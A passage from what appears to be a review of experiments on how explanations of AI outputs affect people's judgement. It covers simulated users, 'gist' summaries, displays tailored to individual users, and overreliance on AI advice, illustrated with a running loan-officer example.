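If the bank's results looked like those for wine and the officers had to work from memory, the designer would choose weights. With the display always on screen, weights would raise accuracy by 3.4 points but add 2.5 seconds per case, which is worthwhile only if the designer values saving a second less than about 1.4 points of accuracy. If the results looked like those for mushrooms, the flow chart would be better in both situations.

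The simulation can also show why a display fails. When simulated users tried to reverse the AI's answer about a wine by moving a value across a cut-off in the flow chart, they reversed the chart's answer 61.3% of the time but the AI's only 33.2% of the time. Training people to read the chart more carefully would not fix this, because the chart's cut-offs are in the wrong places.

*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) models people reading feature attributions and uses that model to run experiments that would be expensive with real participants, simulating 100 users for each combination of conditions. As the number of attributes rose from one to nine, simulated users became less accurate without explanations and more accurate when they saw attributions with plus and minus signs. The paper presents these results as hypotheses for later studies with people.

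The data already collected from 335 people give designers firmer evidence. When the display showed signed scores, everyone whose answers were not random seemed to add up the scores. When it showed only how important each attribute was, without the direction, the model classified people as ignoring the explanation in 22–35% of test sessions. Removing the minus signs to simplify a chart may therefore make it harder to use.

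### Testing the choices on real people

Screening explanations with simulated users is older than CoXAM. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained algorithms on the information that participants would see and measured how well the algorithms did the participants' task. If an algorithm cannot extract the answer from an explanation, people probably can't either. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared this method with an earlier study of people detecting fraud. Neither the simulation nor the earlier study found a difference between three kinds of explanation. This agreement is weak support for the method, because the comparison had too little data to detect modest differences.

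*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to predict which explanations would work best for three tasks, then tested the predictions with people. The simulated users could learn only very simple rules, and some could take in only the two largest scores in an explanation. The simulations suggested that faithful explanations would work best for predicting an AI's answer and for checking whether it had used a forbidden attribute, such as gender in a loan decision. For "what if" questions, they suggested that stable explanations, which stay much the same for similar cases, would work best. The results with people matched the predictions on all three tasks. But Nofshin and colleagues had designed the AI's behaviour so that faithfulness and stability would conflict, and their method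 selects the test cases most likely to reveal a difference, so the differences could be much smaller in ordinary use.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) came closest to testing whether a model of the user can improve real decisions. Li and Yin trained a neural network on the choices of 272 people who had seen an AI's recommendations and explanations. The network predicted 65–79% of their decisions correctly, depending on the task. Software then adjusted the scores in new explanations until the network predicted that people would make the decision most likely to be right. In three of four tasks, including judging whether a defendant would reoffend, new participants who saw these scores made more accurate decisions than those who saw SHAP or LIME explanations.

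However, the scores started as random numbers rather than coming from the AI's computation, and the only constraint was that together they had to favour the AI's recommendation. Li and Yin's method is close to a working version of a tool Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined, which improves decisions by highlighting words the model never used. The experiment shows that a model of the user can be accurate enough to change people's decisions, but not that people understood the AI better. Li and Yin also used the same method to make other participants' decisions less fair.

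### What the simulated users leave out

CoXAM's users deal with six attributes and two possible answers, and Yang and colleagues' participants chose between two labels. A loan officer may have to consider dozens of attributes, and someone reading a chatbot's explanation has to work out which facts in it matter. CoXAM also starts with information that the researchers have extracted from the display, so a designer cannot use it to find out whether the print is too small or the colours are confusing.

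The settings also came from an unusual group of people. Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 others, nearly half of everyone who took part in the CoXAM study, because they failed questions about how the displays worked. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people reason with an explanation they have understood. But a bank cannot exclude applicants who misread its letter, and a simulation based on the remaining participants will probably make any display look easier than it is.

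Designers who use these models still need to ask people how they think. CoXAM's strategies came from 24 students thinking aloud, and it cannot simulate a strategy that none of them used. For example, an experienced loan officer might look at the flow chart and then decide that the applicant resembles someone who defaulted last year. Rawshan and colleagues recommend interviewing the intended users before building such a model and testing the final design on them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes that simulations cannot yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases affect people's decisions.

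A larger problem is that users rarely need to predict an AI's answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats this ability as a minimum requirement for understanding, and cautions that it does not necessarily carry over to how well people and AI systems perform together. The experiments also removed much of what an answer would normally mean to someone. Rawshan and colleagues called the mushrooms "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of edible and poisonous, to keep prior knowledge from affecting the results. CoXAM can therefore estimate whether a person will predict "Type 2", but it cannot represent the gist that the mushroom could kill them.

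Neither Yang and colleagues nor Rawshan and colleagues used their models to choose a design and then checked whether it helped people with their own work. The bank could test this by giving some officers the display that did best in the simulation and others the one that did worst, then comparing how often each group caught the scoring model's mistakes.

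## Whether stating the meaning of an output improves judgement

If people decide on the gist of an output, as fuzzy-trace theory holds, a display that states the gist should help them judge better than one that gives only the figures. Few researchers have tested displays as the bank could, by changing what people see and scoring their judgements. Three studies bear directly on the prediction, but only two changed what people saw. A fourth, with doctors, was still at the planning stage in 2025.

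### Making sense of results and explaining them

The earliest study is Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski's *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*. It took place at an event where four teams had each built a system that assembles machine learning models automatically. The user imports data, explores it and states a problem, and the system proposes several models for the user to rank. The researchers recruited 86 people, some data scientists and others specialists in subjects such as botany or counter-terrorism, but only 43 completed a test of at least one system.

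These people then rated their agreement with statements such as "The system's results make sense to me". Each statement also appeared in a negative form, and the researchers averaged the two ratings, leaving 39 items. They then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of items that people answer in similar ways and attributes each group to an underlying factor. An item's loading measures how strongly it is related to a factor.

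The analysis produced four factors: discovering new things, making sense of the results, explaining how the system generated them, and using its charts. The researchers call the second "interpretability" and the third "explainability", as Broniatowski does elsewhere. These are the main items for those two factors, with a dash for loadings of 0.4 or less:

| Item | Making sense of results | Explaining how they arose |
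|---|---|---|
| The results make sense to me | 0.94 | – |
| I can explain what the results mean | 0.88 | – |
| I can make sense of what the results are saying | 0.87 | – |
| I can explain the reasoning behind the predictions | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| The system explained how I got a particular prediction | – | 0.51 |
| The system let me see how it made predictions | – | 0.50 |

The interpretability factor is clear, but the explainability factor is weak. It accounts for only 5% of the variation in people's answers, and the item most strongly related to it is even more strongly related to the interpretability factor.

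The sample was also very small for this method. The researchers had to estimate 741 correlations among 39 items from only 43 people, so chance could easily have split one factor in two or merged two into one. They report a correlation of 0.33 between interpretability and explainability. For an ordinary correlation in a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.57.

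A larger study found much more overlap. Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, gave shorter versions of the two scales to 205 people, and the scores correlated at 0.74. Random error in the answers makes such a correlation look weaker than it is. Correcting for this with the reliabilities they report, 0.91 and 0.89, gives

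0.74 / √(0.91 × 0.89) = 0.82

People who felt able to make sense of the output therefore usually felt able to explain where it came from as well. The two feelings may still be distinct, just as height and weight are distinct but correlated. However, the first study was meant to show that people encode interpretations and explanations separately and in parallel, and questionnaire answers can't establish how people store information.

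### Who found the results interpretable

Thirty-eight of the 43 people also took tests of their skills and personality. Scores on two numeracy tests correlated with scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer, and the researchers combined these scores into one factor. People who scored one unit higher on this factor rated the results 0.53 units more interpretable (standard error 0.23).

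This supports only part of the researchers' prediction. They expected interpretability to be associated with numeracy, expertise in data science, and need for cognition, which is a person's enjoyment of effortful thinking. But need for cognition grouped with traits such as extraversion, and self-rated expertise grouped with confidence in one's mathematical ability. Neither group remained in the regression for interpretability. The software chose predictors by adding and removing them until the fit stopped improving, which tends to make the remaining predictors look stronger than they would in a new sample.

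The researchers also write that using "System A" was the strongest predictor of a meaningful interpretation. In their regression table, however, System B has the larger coefficient, 2.14 against 1.95. The coefficients are also hard to interpret, because a regression like this normally compares three systems with the fourth, but this one has a coefficient for all four. The users listed for the four systems total 37, but the regression includes 38 people, so each coefficient may compare a system's users with a single unclassified person.

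The researchers argue from these results that designers should first find out what users' mental representations are and then build systems around them. The study did not test this. The four systems differed in many ways at once, and nobody adapted a display to users' mental representations and checked whether it helped. The ratings also measured only whether people felt they understood the results. The recommendation is an inference from fuzzy-trace theory, and the study barely changes how plausible it is.

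### A bottom line for suspicious links

In their 2024 study, Gleaves and Broniatowski did change what people saw. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them to use Information Tracer, a tool that tracks how a web link spreads on social media. Each person judged whether one of three links was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. All three led to false stories about COVID-19, so participants only had to judge whether someone was organising their spread.

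The tool provides three relevant figures. The first, the breakout score, counts the other platforms where a link has attracted significant attention. The second is the average number of tweets per user who shared the link, and the third is the share of tweets from the most active 10% of users.

| | "Definitely coordinated" | "Possibly coordinated" | "Not coordinated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout score | 2 | 3 | 1 |
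| Tweets per user | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Share from the most active 10% | 19.5% | 16.8% | 11.1% |

Gleaves and Broniatowski took the correct answers from these same figures. They labelled a link "definitely coordinated" if it was above average on all three and "not coordinated" if it was above average on none. The link in the middle had an unusually high breakout score but was not above average on the other two. They had no outside evidence about any of the links, such as a platform finding that the accounts were fake. The study therefore measured whether people read the tool as its designers intended, which is not quite the same as whether they could detect a campaign.

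Everyone received a "verbatim" tutorial that described the screen and how the tool calculates each figure. For example, an article shared widely on Twitter but hardly at all elsewhere has a breakout score of 1. A randomly chosen group then read a second text, headed "The Bottom Line", which explained that most links score 1 or lower and that a high score might indicate a campaign, because a story on more platforms can reach and manipulate more people.

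Participants rated their link from −3 (strongly disagree that it was part of a campaign) to +3 (strongly agree). The published regression coefficients give these averages:

| Link | Verbatim tutorial only | Verbatim and gist | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely coordinated | 0.16 | 0.60 | +0.44 |
| Possibly coordinated | 0.01 | 0.44 | +0.43 |
| Not coordinated | −0.86 | −1.43 | −0.57 |

The gist text doubled the gap in ratings between the first link and the last, from 1.02 points to 2.03. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but small. It accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings after setting aside the study's other effects, compared with 24% for the link people saw.

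None of the changes for the three individual links was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.42 to 0.70). Even without that correction, the largest change, for the uncoordinated link, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). People who had only the verbatim tutorial also rated the definitely coordinated link significantly higher than the uncoordinated one. Gleaves and Broniatowski therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the figures were not very helpful without an explanation of their gist.

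The gist text may not have improved judgement of the possibly coordinated link. On a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", an answer near zero seems right for a link that is only possibly part of a campaign, and the verbatim group averaged 0.01. The gist group leaned more towards agreement and rated this link almost as high as the definite one. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this, since the simplest gist distinguishes some sign of coordination from none. Treating the two links alike would be sensible when deciding which links to investigate, but it could be a serious mistake when deciding which accounts to ban.

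The study used only one link in each category, so it also can't show how much the result depends on these particular stories. For example, someone who finds a claim about Bill Gates absurd may suspect a campaign regardless of the figures.

### Gist or knowledge?

The two groups differed in what they had learned as well as in how they had learned it. Gleaves and Broniatowski describe the comparison as one between people who received the gist and people who received the same information as verbatim figures. But the verbatim tutorial didn't explain why the tool's designers had chosen those figures or how to interpret them. According to Gleaves and Broniatowski's appendices, which reproduce both tutorials, the gist text added several facts:

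- High values on each of the three figures may be signs of coordination.
- Campaigns often depend on a small number of very active users.
- A share of 18% from the most active users is about average, and 33% is much higher.
- Accounts that post the same content at the same time may be coordinating.

The screen already displayed averages, so people in the verbatim group could see that a link was above average. They still had to guess whether that was suspicious, because a story that many people share for innocent reasons would also spread to several platforms.

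A third tutorial could separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of gist. It might tell people to count how many of the three figures exceed the average, and to treat three as "definitely", one or two as "possibly" and none as "not". This would give them all they need to answer correctly without explaining what any figure means. If they did as well as the gist group, the benefit would have come from having a rule, but if the gist group did better, that would be evidence that meaning itself helps.

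A supporter of the theory could reply that the distinction is artificial, because a gist is information interpreted with background knowledge, and people who lack the knowledge can't form the gist. That may be true, but it makes the result less surprising, since hardly anyone doubts that people use a figure better once they are told whether a high value is good or bad. The study is still useful to designers, because many tools display scores without that explanation.

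The gist group also had more to read, which may have helped by making people think about the task for longer. Gleaves and Broniatowski could not measure reading time reliably, because participants might have left a tutorial open in another window. They point out that fatigue can't explain the verbatim group's weaker results, since the gist group read the same tutorial and more.

The gist text also did not clearly make the tool feel more interpretable. Ratings of interpretability, on a scale from −4 to +4, were 0.37 points higher with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). People who found the tool more interpretable did distinguish better between the links, mainly because they rated the uncoordinated one lower. For each extra point of interpretability, the rating of that link fell by 0.27, while the rating of the definitely coordinated link rose by 0.11 and that of the possibly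 coordinated link by 0.01. Gleaves and Broniatowski thought of this analysis after seeing the other results, so it needs repeating with new participants.

### Two kinds of summary from the same notes

Kexin Quan and Jessie Chin avoided much of the problem of extra knowledge in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*. Their chatbot, SERA, summarises notes that people wrote themselves, so its gist and verbatim versions start from the same information.

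Participants chose between two options, such as two apartments. They clicked to reveal one fact at a time about either option and stopped when they felt ready to choose. One option was better according to importance scores that other people had helped to check. Some participants had no chatbot. The others could type notes and request a summary, either gist or verbatim depending on their group. After each summary, SERA asked about their priorities or what they still needed to know.

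Quan and Chin also varied the order of the facts. In one sequence the most important facts came first, in another the facts seemed to become less important before the most valuable ones appeared, and in a third the order was random. Everyone went through all three.

They ran two experiments with 54 people each. The first used realistic choices of apartments, shares and medicines. The second used made-up subjects, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and charged people points for each fact they revealed. Its main results were as follows:

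| Comparison in the second experiment | Difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with summaries and without | 0.18 higher with summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Accuracy with gist and verbatim summaries overall | 0.01 | No |
| Gist's advantage in accuracy in random order, relative to the other orders | 0.34 | Yes |
| Confidence in the information with gist and verbatim summaries | 0.74 higher with gist, on a seven-point scale | Yes |
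| Facts revealed with summaries and without | 9.4 more with summaries | Yes |
| People who stopped searching at about the right time | 44.4% with gist, 41.7% with verbatim | No |

The best-supported finding, which appeared in both experiments, is that people chose correctly more often with summaries, especially when the facts came in random order. The text of the summaries may not be responsible, because people with SERA also took notes and answered questions about their priorities, and either activity could have helped on its own.

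The evidence that gist works better than verbatim detail is much less secure. People felt more confident with gist summaries, but their overall accuracy was practically the same. Gist had an advantage in random order, but only in the second experiment. In the first, the significant difference between the two kinds of summary involved the two ordered sequences, and that result did not recur in the second. Because each experiment found a different interaction, chance could plausibly explain both.

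Quan and Chin also suggest that gist helps people stop searching in time, whereas verbatim summaries keep them checking. In the first experiment, 80% of the verbatim group searched for too long in the sequence where the best facts came late, and only 31.8% of the gist group stopped within the best range. The verbatim group had 15 people, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). In the second experiment, half of each group stopped within the best range in that sequence. The stopping figures cover only the two ordered sequences, so they don't support Quan and Chin's heading, which reports less oversampling in random order.

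However, the two kinds of summary may affect how people search. With verbatim summaries, 31% of early searches compared the options systematically, against 11% with gist summaries. People with gist summaries more often switched between the options without a clear pattern (20% against 2%). The difference was highly significant, but the test, like the one for MIND-X, treated repeated measurements of the same person as independent. It's also unclear which way of searching is better.

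People with summaries chose more accurately but searched for more facts, and each fact took three points off their score. A correct choice added 50. If the 9.4 extra facts were per choice, they lost about 28 more points by searching, while their 0.18 gain in accuracy earned them only about 9 (0.18 × 50). They could have recovered the rest only through smaller bonuses for identifying the most valuable facts. Quan and Chin conclude that SERA made people more efficient, but people spent almost the same average time per fact with and without it.

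The experiments do not show how well the result would carry over to explanations of a model. SERA summarised evidence that people had chosen and written down, whereas a loan officer has to interpret a score that a model produced from evidence the officer may not have seen.

### A planned test with doctors

Broniatowski and colleagues have designed a study that would come much closer to real decisions made with a model. It concerns emergency department patients with a cough or sore throat. Two models, built from records at Tan Tock Seng Hospital in Singapore, estimate whether the infection is viral, in which case antibiotics won't help. One is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, and the other is a decision tree.

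Medical students, junior doctors and senior doctors would each join one of seven groups. One group would have no model. Each of the other six would see one of the two models with a verbatim explanation, a gist explanation from a computer scientist's perspective, or a gist explanation from a clinician's. Comparing the two gist explanations would help show whose gist a tool should convey, which the Information Tracer study could not do.

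Each participant would then decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for each of eight patients, including a woman of 39 who has had a cough and fever for nine days. The patients cover every combination of whether withholding antibiotics agrees with the official guideline, with a physician's usual gist of such a case, and with the model's output. A doctor who follows the model even when it conflicts with the other two is deferring to it, while one who follows the guideline throughout may not be using the model.

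Broniatowski and colleagues expect experienced doctors to rely on gist and pay less attention to the model's output, and people with a poorer grasp of the gist to defer to the model even when it is wrong. Some evidence already supports the role of gist in these decisions. In *Gist Representations and Decision-Making Processes Affecting Antibiotic Prescribing for Children*, Marti, Hamdy and Broniatowski (2022) found that clinicians' gist representations mediated their decisions about antibiotics for children with ear infections, and that less experienced clinicians tended to hedge. The study did not examine how clinicians respond to a model.

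Broniatowski and colleagues propose that people will agree with a model more often if they can interpret and explain it. Agreement could be a misleading measure, because a doctor who understands a model well should sometimes agree with it less, for instance after recognising a kind of patient it handles badly. Their prediction about experienced doctors also implies that understanding can accompany less agreement. They could use the eight cases to score decisions against the guideline as well.

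When the team presented the plan, they had not yet run a pilot or finalised the patient descriptions and questionnaire. They do not appear to have published any results since.

### Tailoring the display to the person

Stating the gist may help some people more than others. Gleaves and Broniatowski cite a 2003 study by Hibbard and Peters in which highlighting the meaning of information helped less numerate people understand it and make better decisions. They also cite Cozmuta and colleagues, who found that pictures of a medicine's risks and benefits made patients more willing to take it when the pictures also explained the gist. The effect was strongest in patients with low numeracy. However, patients can become more willing to take a medicine without judging it better.

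One group's greater need for the gist doesn't by itself justify separate displays. Suppose that stating the gist raises accuracy from 60% to 70% among loan officers who are bad with numbers and from 80% to 82% among those who are good with them (the figures are invented). Both groups gain, so the bank should give the gist to everybody, even though the first group gains more. It would have a reason to tailor the display only if the gist made the second group less accurate or took them more time than it was worth.

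None of the studies of gist has found such a reversal. Gleaves and Broniatowski report that the effect of their tutorial remained after they took account of numeracy, cognitive reflection and work experience. These traits therefore don't explain the effect, but the analysis doesn't show whether the tutorial helped some people more than others. Comparing the tutorial's effect between two equal halves of the sample would double the margin of error, so detecting a difference as large as the effect itself would take about four times as many people, or about 820 instead of 205.

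Gleaves and Broniatowski nonetheless recommend tailoring output to users' confidence and abilities. They also conclude that gist benefits users regardless of individual differences, which, if true, weakens the case for tailoring. Their data better support the more modest claim that people who are good with numbers, and people who believe they are, find output easier to interpret.

Most evidence on need for cognition comes from studies of other kinds of explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. Some had no AI, and some saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. The rest also saw similar past cases, a SHAP chart, a rule, or examples of changes that would reverse the prediction. The researchers split participants at the median need-for-cognition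 score and compared the two halves.

They had expected people who enjoy effortful thinking, or are high in "need for cognition", to make more accurate decisions with explanations and find the task easier. Neither difference appeared (p = 0.78 and p = 0.47), and using the original scores instead of two groups gave the same result. The estimate for accuracy is fairly precise. If people low in need for cognition were right 60% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for people high in it would run from about 56% to 65%. Both groups also ranked the information in the same order of importance, with the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last.

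Cau and Spano still recommend tailoring explanation styles to users' personality traits. Their results don't support using this trait, although they don't rule out others. Comparing average accuracy also can't show whether one group did best with rules and the other with examples, which a designer would need to know.

The earlier findings on need for cognition that Cau and Spano summarise are mixed. Millecamp and colleagues found that explanations of music recommendations raised the confidence of people low in the trait and lowered that of people high in it. In the follow-up, the trait made no difference to how people perceived explanations. Participants had to open the explanations in the first study but always saw them in the second. Buçinca and colleagues found that people high in the trait generally performed better when the interface pushed them to think before accepting advice about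 food. The trait may therefore matter most when people have to make an effort to obtain or use an explanation. If so, a designer could reduce the trait's effect by displaying the important part of the explanation automatically, without measuring anyone's personality.

People's wish for explanations is also a poor guide to whether explanations improve judgement. In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues tested the working memory of 215 people and asked how important it was to understand an AI's decisions about skin cancer detection, car insurance prices and a social media feed. Working memory was unrelated to the answers. People who rated their own intellect highly wanted explanations slightly more, but only for car insurance. The situation mattered more consistently, since people wanted explanations less for the social media feed than for the other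 two. But the study didn't measure whether the people who wanted explanations would have judged better with them.

A designer who did want to tailor a display would have to find out which version each person needs, and asking people about their expertise could backfire. In the 2024 study, people who reported more experience in data science scored lower on the numeracy test (a correlation of −0.56) and were worse at copying the correct figures from the screen (also −0.56). Some may have exaggerated their experience or rushed through the survey, as people doing small paid tasks online sometimes do. Whatever the reason, a system that gave the detailed version to self-described experts would have given it to many of the people least able to use it.

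A simpler design gives everyone both versions, with the gist first and the figures underneath. The group that did better with Information Tracer had both, and no study has shown that people judge better when a designer removes the figures. A loan officer could read "well short of the threshold, mainly because of late payments" and still check that the score was 40.

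## Whether explanations fitted to users mislead them

A loan officer who reads the explanation "well short of the threshold, mainly because of late payments" may refuse the loan without checking the payment records, especially if the officer already believes late payers are bad risks. If the late payments belong to another customer with the same name, the explanation has made a wrong score easier to accept. The officer also wrongly sees the case as further evidence that late payers are bad risks.

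Critics expect explanations fitted to users to mislead them often. Their opponents can reply that faithful displays of a model's internals also mislead people, because people misread them. Experiments support parts of both arguments, but most compare an explanation with no explanation, rather than a familiar explanation with a faithful one.

### Why a familiar explanation is easy to accept

In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) draw on Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who studied how people make sense of surprising events. In Weick's account, people want to understand a situation well enough to get on with what they are doing, so plausibility matters more to them than accuracy. Kaur and colleagues infer that people who have a plausible explanation will not look for an accurate one, and that people with several explanations will adopt one that supports their view of themselves.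 They also expect people's conclusions to depend on the order in which they see the explanations. They illustrate these claims with examples but do not test them.

Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, set out how the outcome depends on both the explanation and its reader:

| Explanation | What the user does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, and agrees with the user's beliefs | Keeps those beliefs | True understanding |
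| Faithful, but conflicts with them | Changes them | True understanding |
| Faithful, but conflicts with them | Keeps them and invents a reason for the output | False understanding |
| Unfaithful | Accepts it | False understanding |
| Unfaithful | Doubts it | No understanding, but less harm |

Users protect themselves from unfaithful explanations mainly by doubting them, and they have little reason to doubt an explanation that repeats their own opinion. Sevastjanova and El-Assady still want designers to take users' mental models into account, because people may reject a faithful explanation that clashes with what they believe. They object to fitting an explanation to users without first making it faithful. They also cite experiments by Lai and Tan in which even random heatmaps increased people's trust in a model's predictions. Some of the danger may therefore come from showing any explanation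 at all, whether or not it is fitted to the user.

### Misreading faithful displays

Experts misread these displays too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), researchers observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two tools, SHAP and InterpretML. InterpretML builds models that show each input's effect separately, like the pneumonia model in which doctors spotted the odd result for asthma. Looking back on this work, Kaur and colleagues report that practitioners could not always judge a model accurately even with explanations, and that access to such tools often led people to trust models too much. They also say that accurate mental models and deliberate reasoning can help practitioners avoid misusing the tools. Observing 11 people can show how misuse happens, but it can't establish how common it is.

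In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's arithmetic. It was simple, with each bathroom, for example, adding $350,000.

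In the first experiment, people who saw the arithmetic of a model with only two inputs were the best at predicting its output. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have improved their estimates. Everyone then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the arithmetic gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

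The arithmetic should have exposed the mistake, since it showed that the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why it did not. The figures may have overloaded people, so that they missed the odd layout. People may also have anchored, meaning that their estimates stayed close to a number they had already seen. Participants had to guess the model's price before giving their own. Those who could see the arithmetic guessed it accurately, so they were already thinking of a price that was too high when they made their own estimate.

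In the third experiment, everyone priced the apartments before hearing about the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the arithmetic disappeared. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's price, but the disadvantage came back, so anchoring on those guesses cannot be the whole explanation. Some participants in the fourth experiment saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the arithmetic no longer made a significant difference. This supports the idea that the arithmetic had distracted people from the apartment itself.

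### How more trust can mean fewer correct decisions

Neither trust nor agreement with an AI shows whether an explanation has helped. In the following invented example, an AI makes recommendations on 100 loan applications and is right about 70 of them. A loan officer works through the applications without explanations, and then an equally difficult set with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
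|---|---|---|
| AI right, officer follows (correct) | 56 | 60 |
| AI right, officer overrules (wrong) | 14 | 10 |
| AI wrong, officer follows (wrong) | 12 | 24 |
| AI wrong, officer overrules (correct) | 18 | 6 |
| **Recommendations followed** | **68** | **84** |
| **Correct decisions** | **74** | **66** |

The officer trusts the AI more and follows it more often. The explanations lead the officer to accept four more right recommendations but also twelve more wrong ones, so the officer makes eight fewer correct decisions.

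If p is the share of recommendations that are right, the change in accuracy is

p × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

Here the officer follows 5.7 percentage points more of the right advice and 40 points more of the wrong advice, so the change is 0.7 × 5.7 − 0.3 × 40 = −8 points. With this AI, which is right 70% of the time, an explanation does harm if it raises the share of wrong advice followed by more than 7/3 times as much as it raises the share of right advice followed. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the explanation would do harm only if that ratio exceeded 19. An explanation that makes people more compliant can therefore be harmful with a weak model and useful with a strong one, even if it never helps anyone recognise a mistake.

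### Discussing a loan decision with a chatbot

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested explanations with 306 people who each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's recommendation and decided again. The AI was right about seven of the ten. One group saw only the recommendations. The other groups could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts and counterfactuals, through a dashboard or one of three chatbots.

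In the table, the two columns on following advice are calculated from the first two columns and the fact that the AI was wrong exactly three times. "Following" means that the final decision matched the recommendation. The last column is He and colleagues' stricter measure. Among cases where a person was right at first and the AI was wrong, it gives the share in which the person kept the right answer.

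| | Agreed with AI | Correct decisions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Kept a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 62% | 76% | 70% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 86% | 85% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 89% | 67% | 90% | 87% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot that raised the user's own reasons | 85% | 64% | 85% | 85% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 89% | 63% | 87% | 93% | 11% |

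Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and the differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.059). People who used the GPT-4 chatbot followed wrong advice at least as often as right advice, and were worse than the other groups given explanations at identifying which facts had most affected the AI's recommendations. All the groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation, since 70% were right.

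He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not measure the illusion directly. The figures in the last column are also rough, because each person saw only three wrong recommendations. The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, so its results are less certain than the comparison among the other four groups.

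All four interfaces used the same explanation methods, so basing a conversation on the model's internals did not prevent overreliance. The GPT-4 chatbot's fluent answers may have increased overreliance.

### Explanations of wrong answers in 2026

Experiments from 2026 also show people following more advice without getting better at spotting mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. A language model gave them predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

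People followed the model significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). In an unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues, much of the extra reliance occurred when the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive text did not increase reliance further, and people took longer to answer after reading it. An explanation may therefore encourage overreliance even when it is not written to persuade.

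*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a better result. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Taken at face value, these changes would make people's decisions more accurate overall if the AI were right more than about a third of the time. But the effect of the explanations did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people could distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

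*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants who read an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. The type of explanation did not affect participants' confidence in their decisions. On a seven-point scale, confidence averaged between 5.80 and 5.86 when the AI was right and was only slightly lower, between 5.59 and 5.76, when it was wrong.

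Feature attributions did not reduce people's agreement with wrong AI recommendations either. For the master's thesis *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) asked people whether short news items were true. Their final answers matched about 61% of the AI's wrong recommendations, with or without SHAP highlighting.

None of these experiments adapted explanations to what each person already believed, so they do not test the critics' main claim. Researchers could test it by asking loan officers which facts matter most to them, then explaining a mixture of right and wrong recommendations. Half the explanations would cite those facts and half would cite others. The critics would be right if citing the officers' chosen facts made them accept more of the wrong recommendations. If it also made them accept more of the right ones, the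 formula above would show whether the bank gained or lost overall.

### What the meta-analyses show

In the meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments in which people worked with generative AI. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

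The gain over people working alone was larger in experiments that provided AI explanations (p = 0.002). This result is more encouraging than the studies above, but it comes from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

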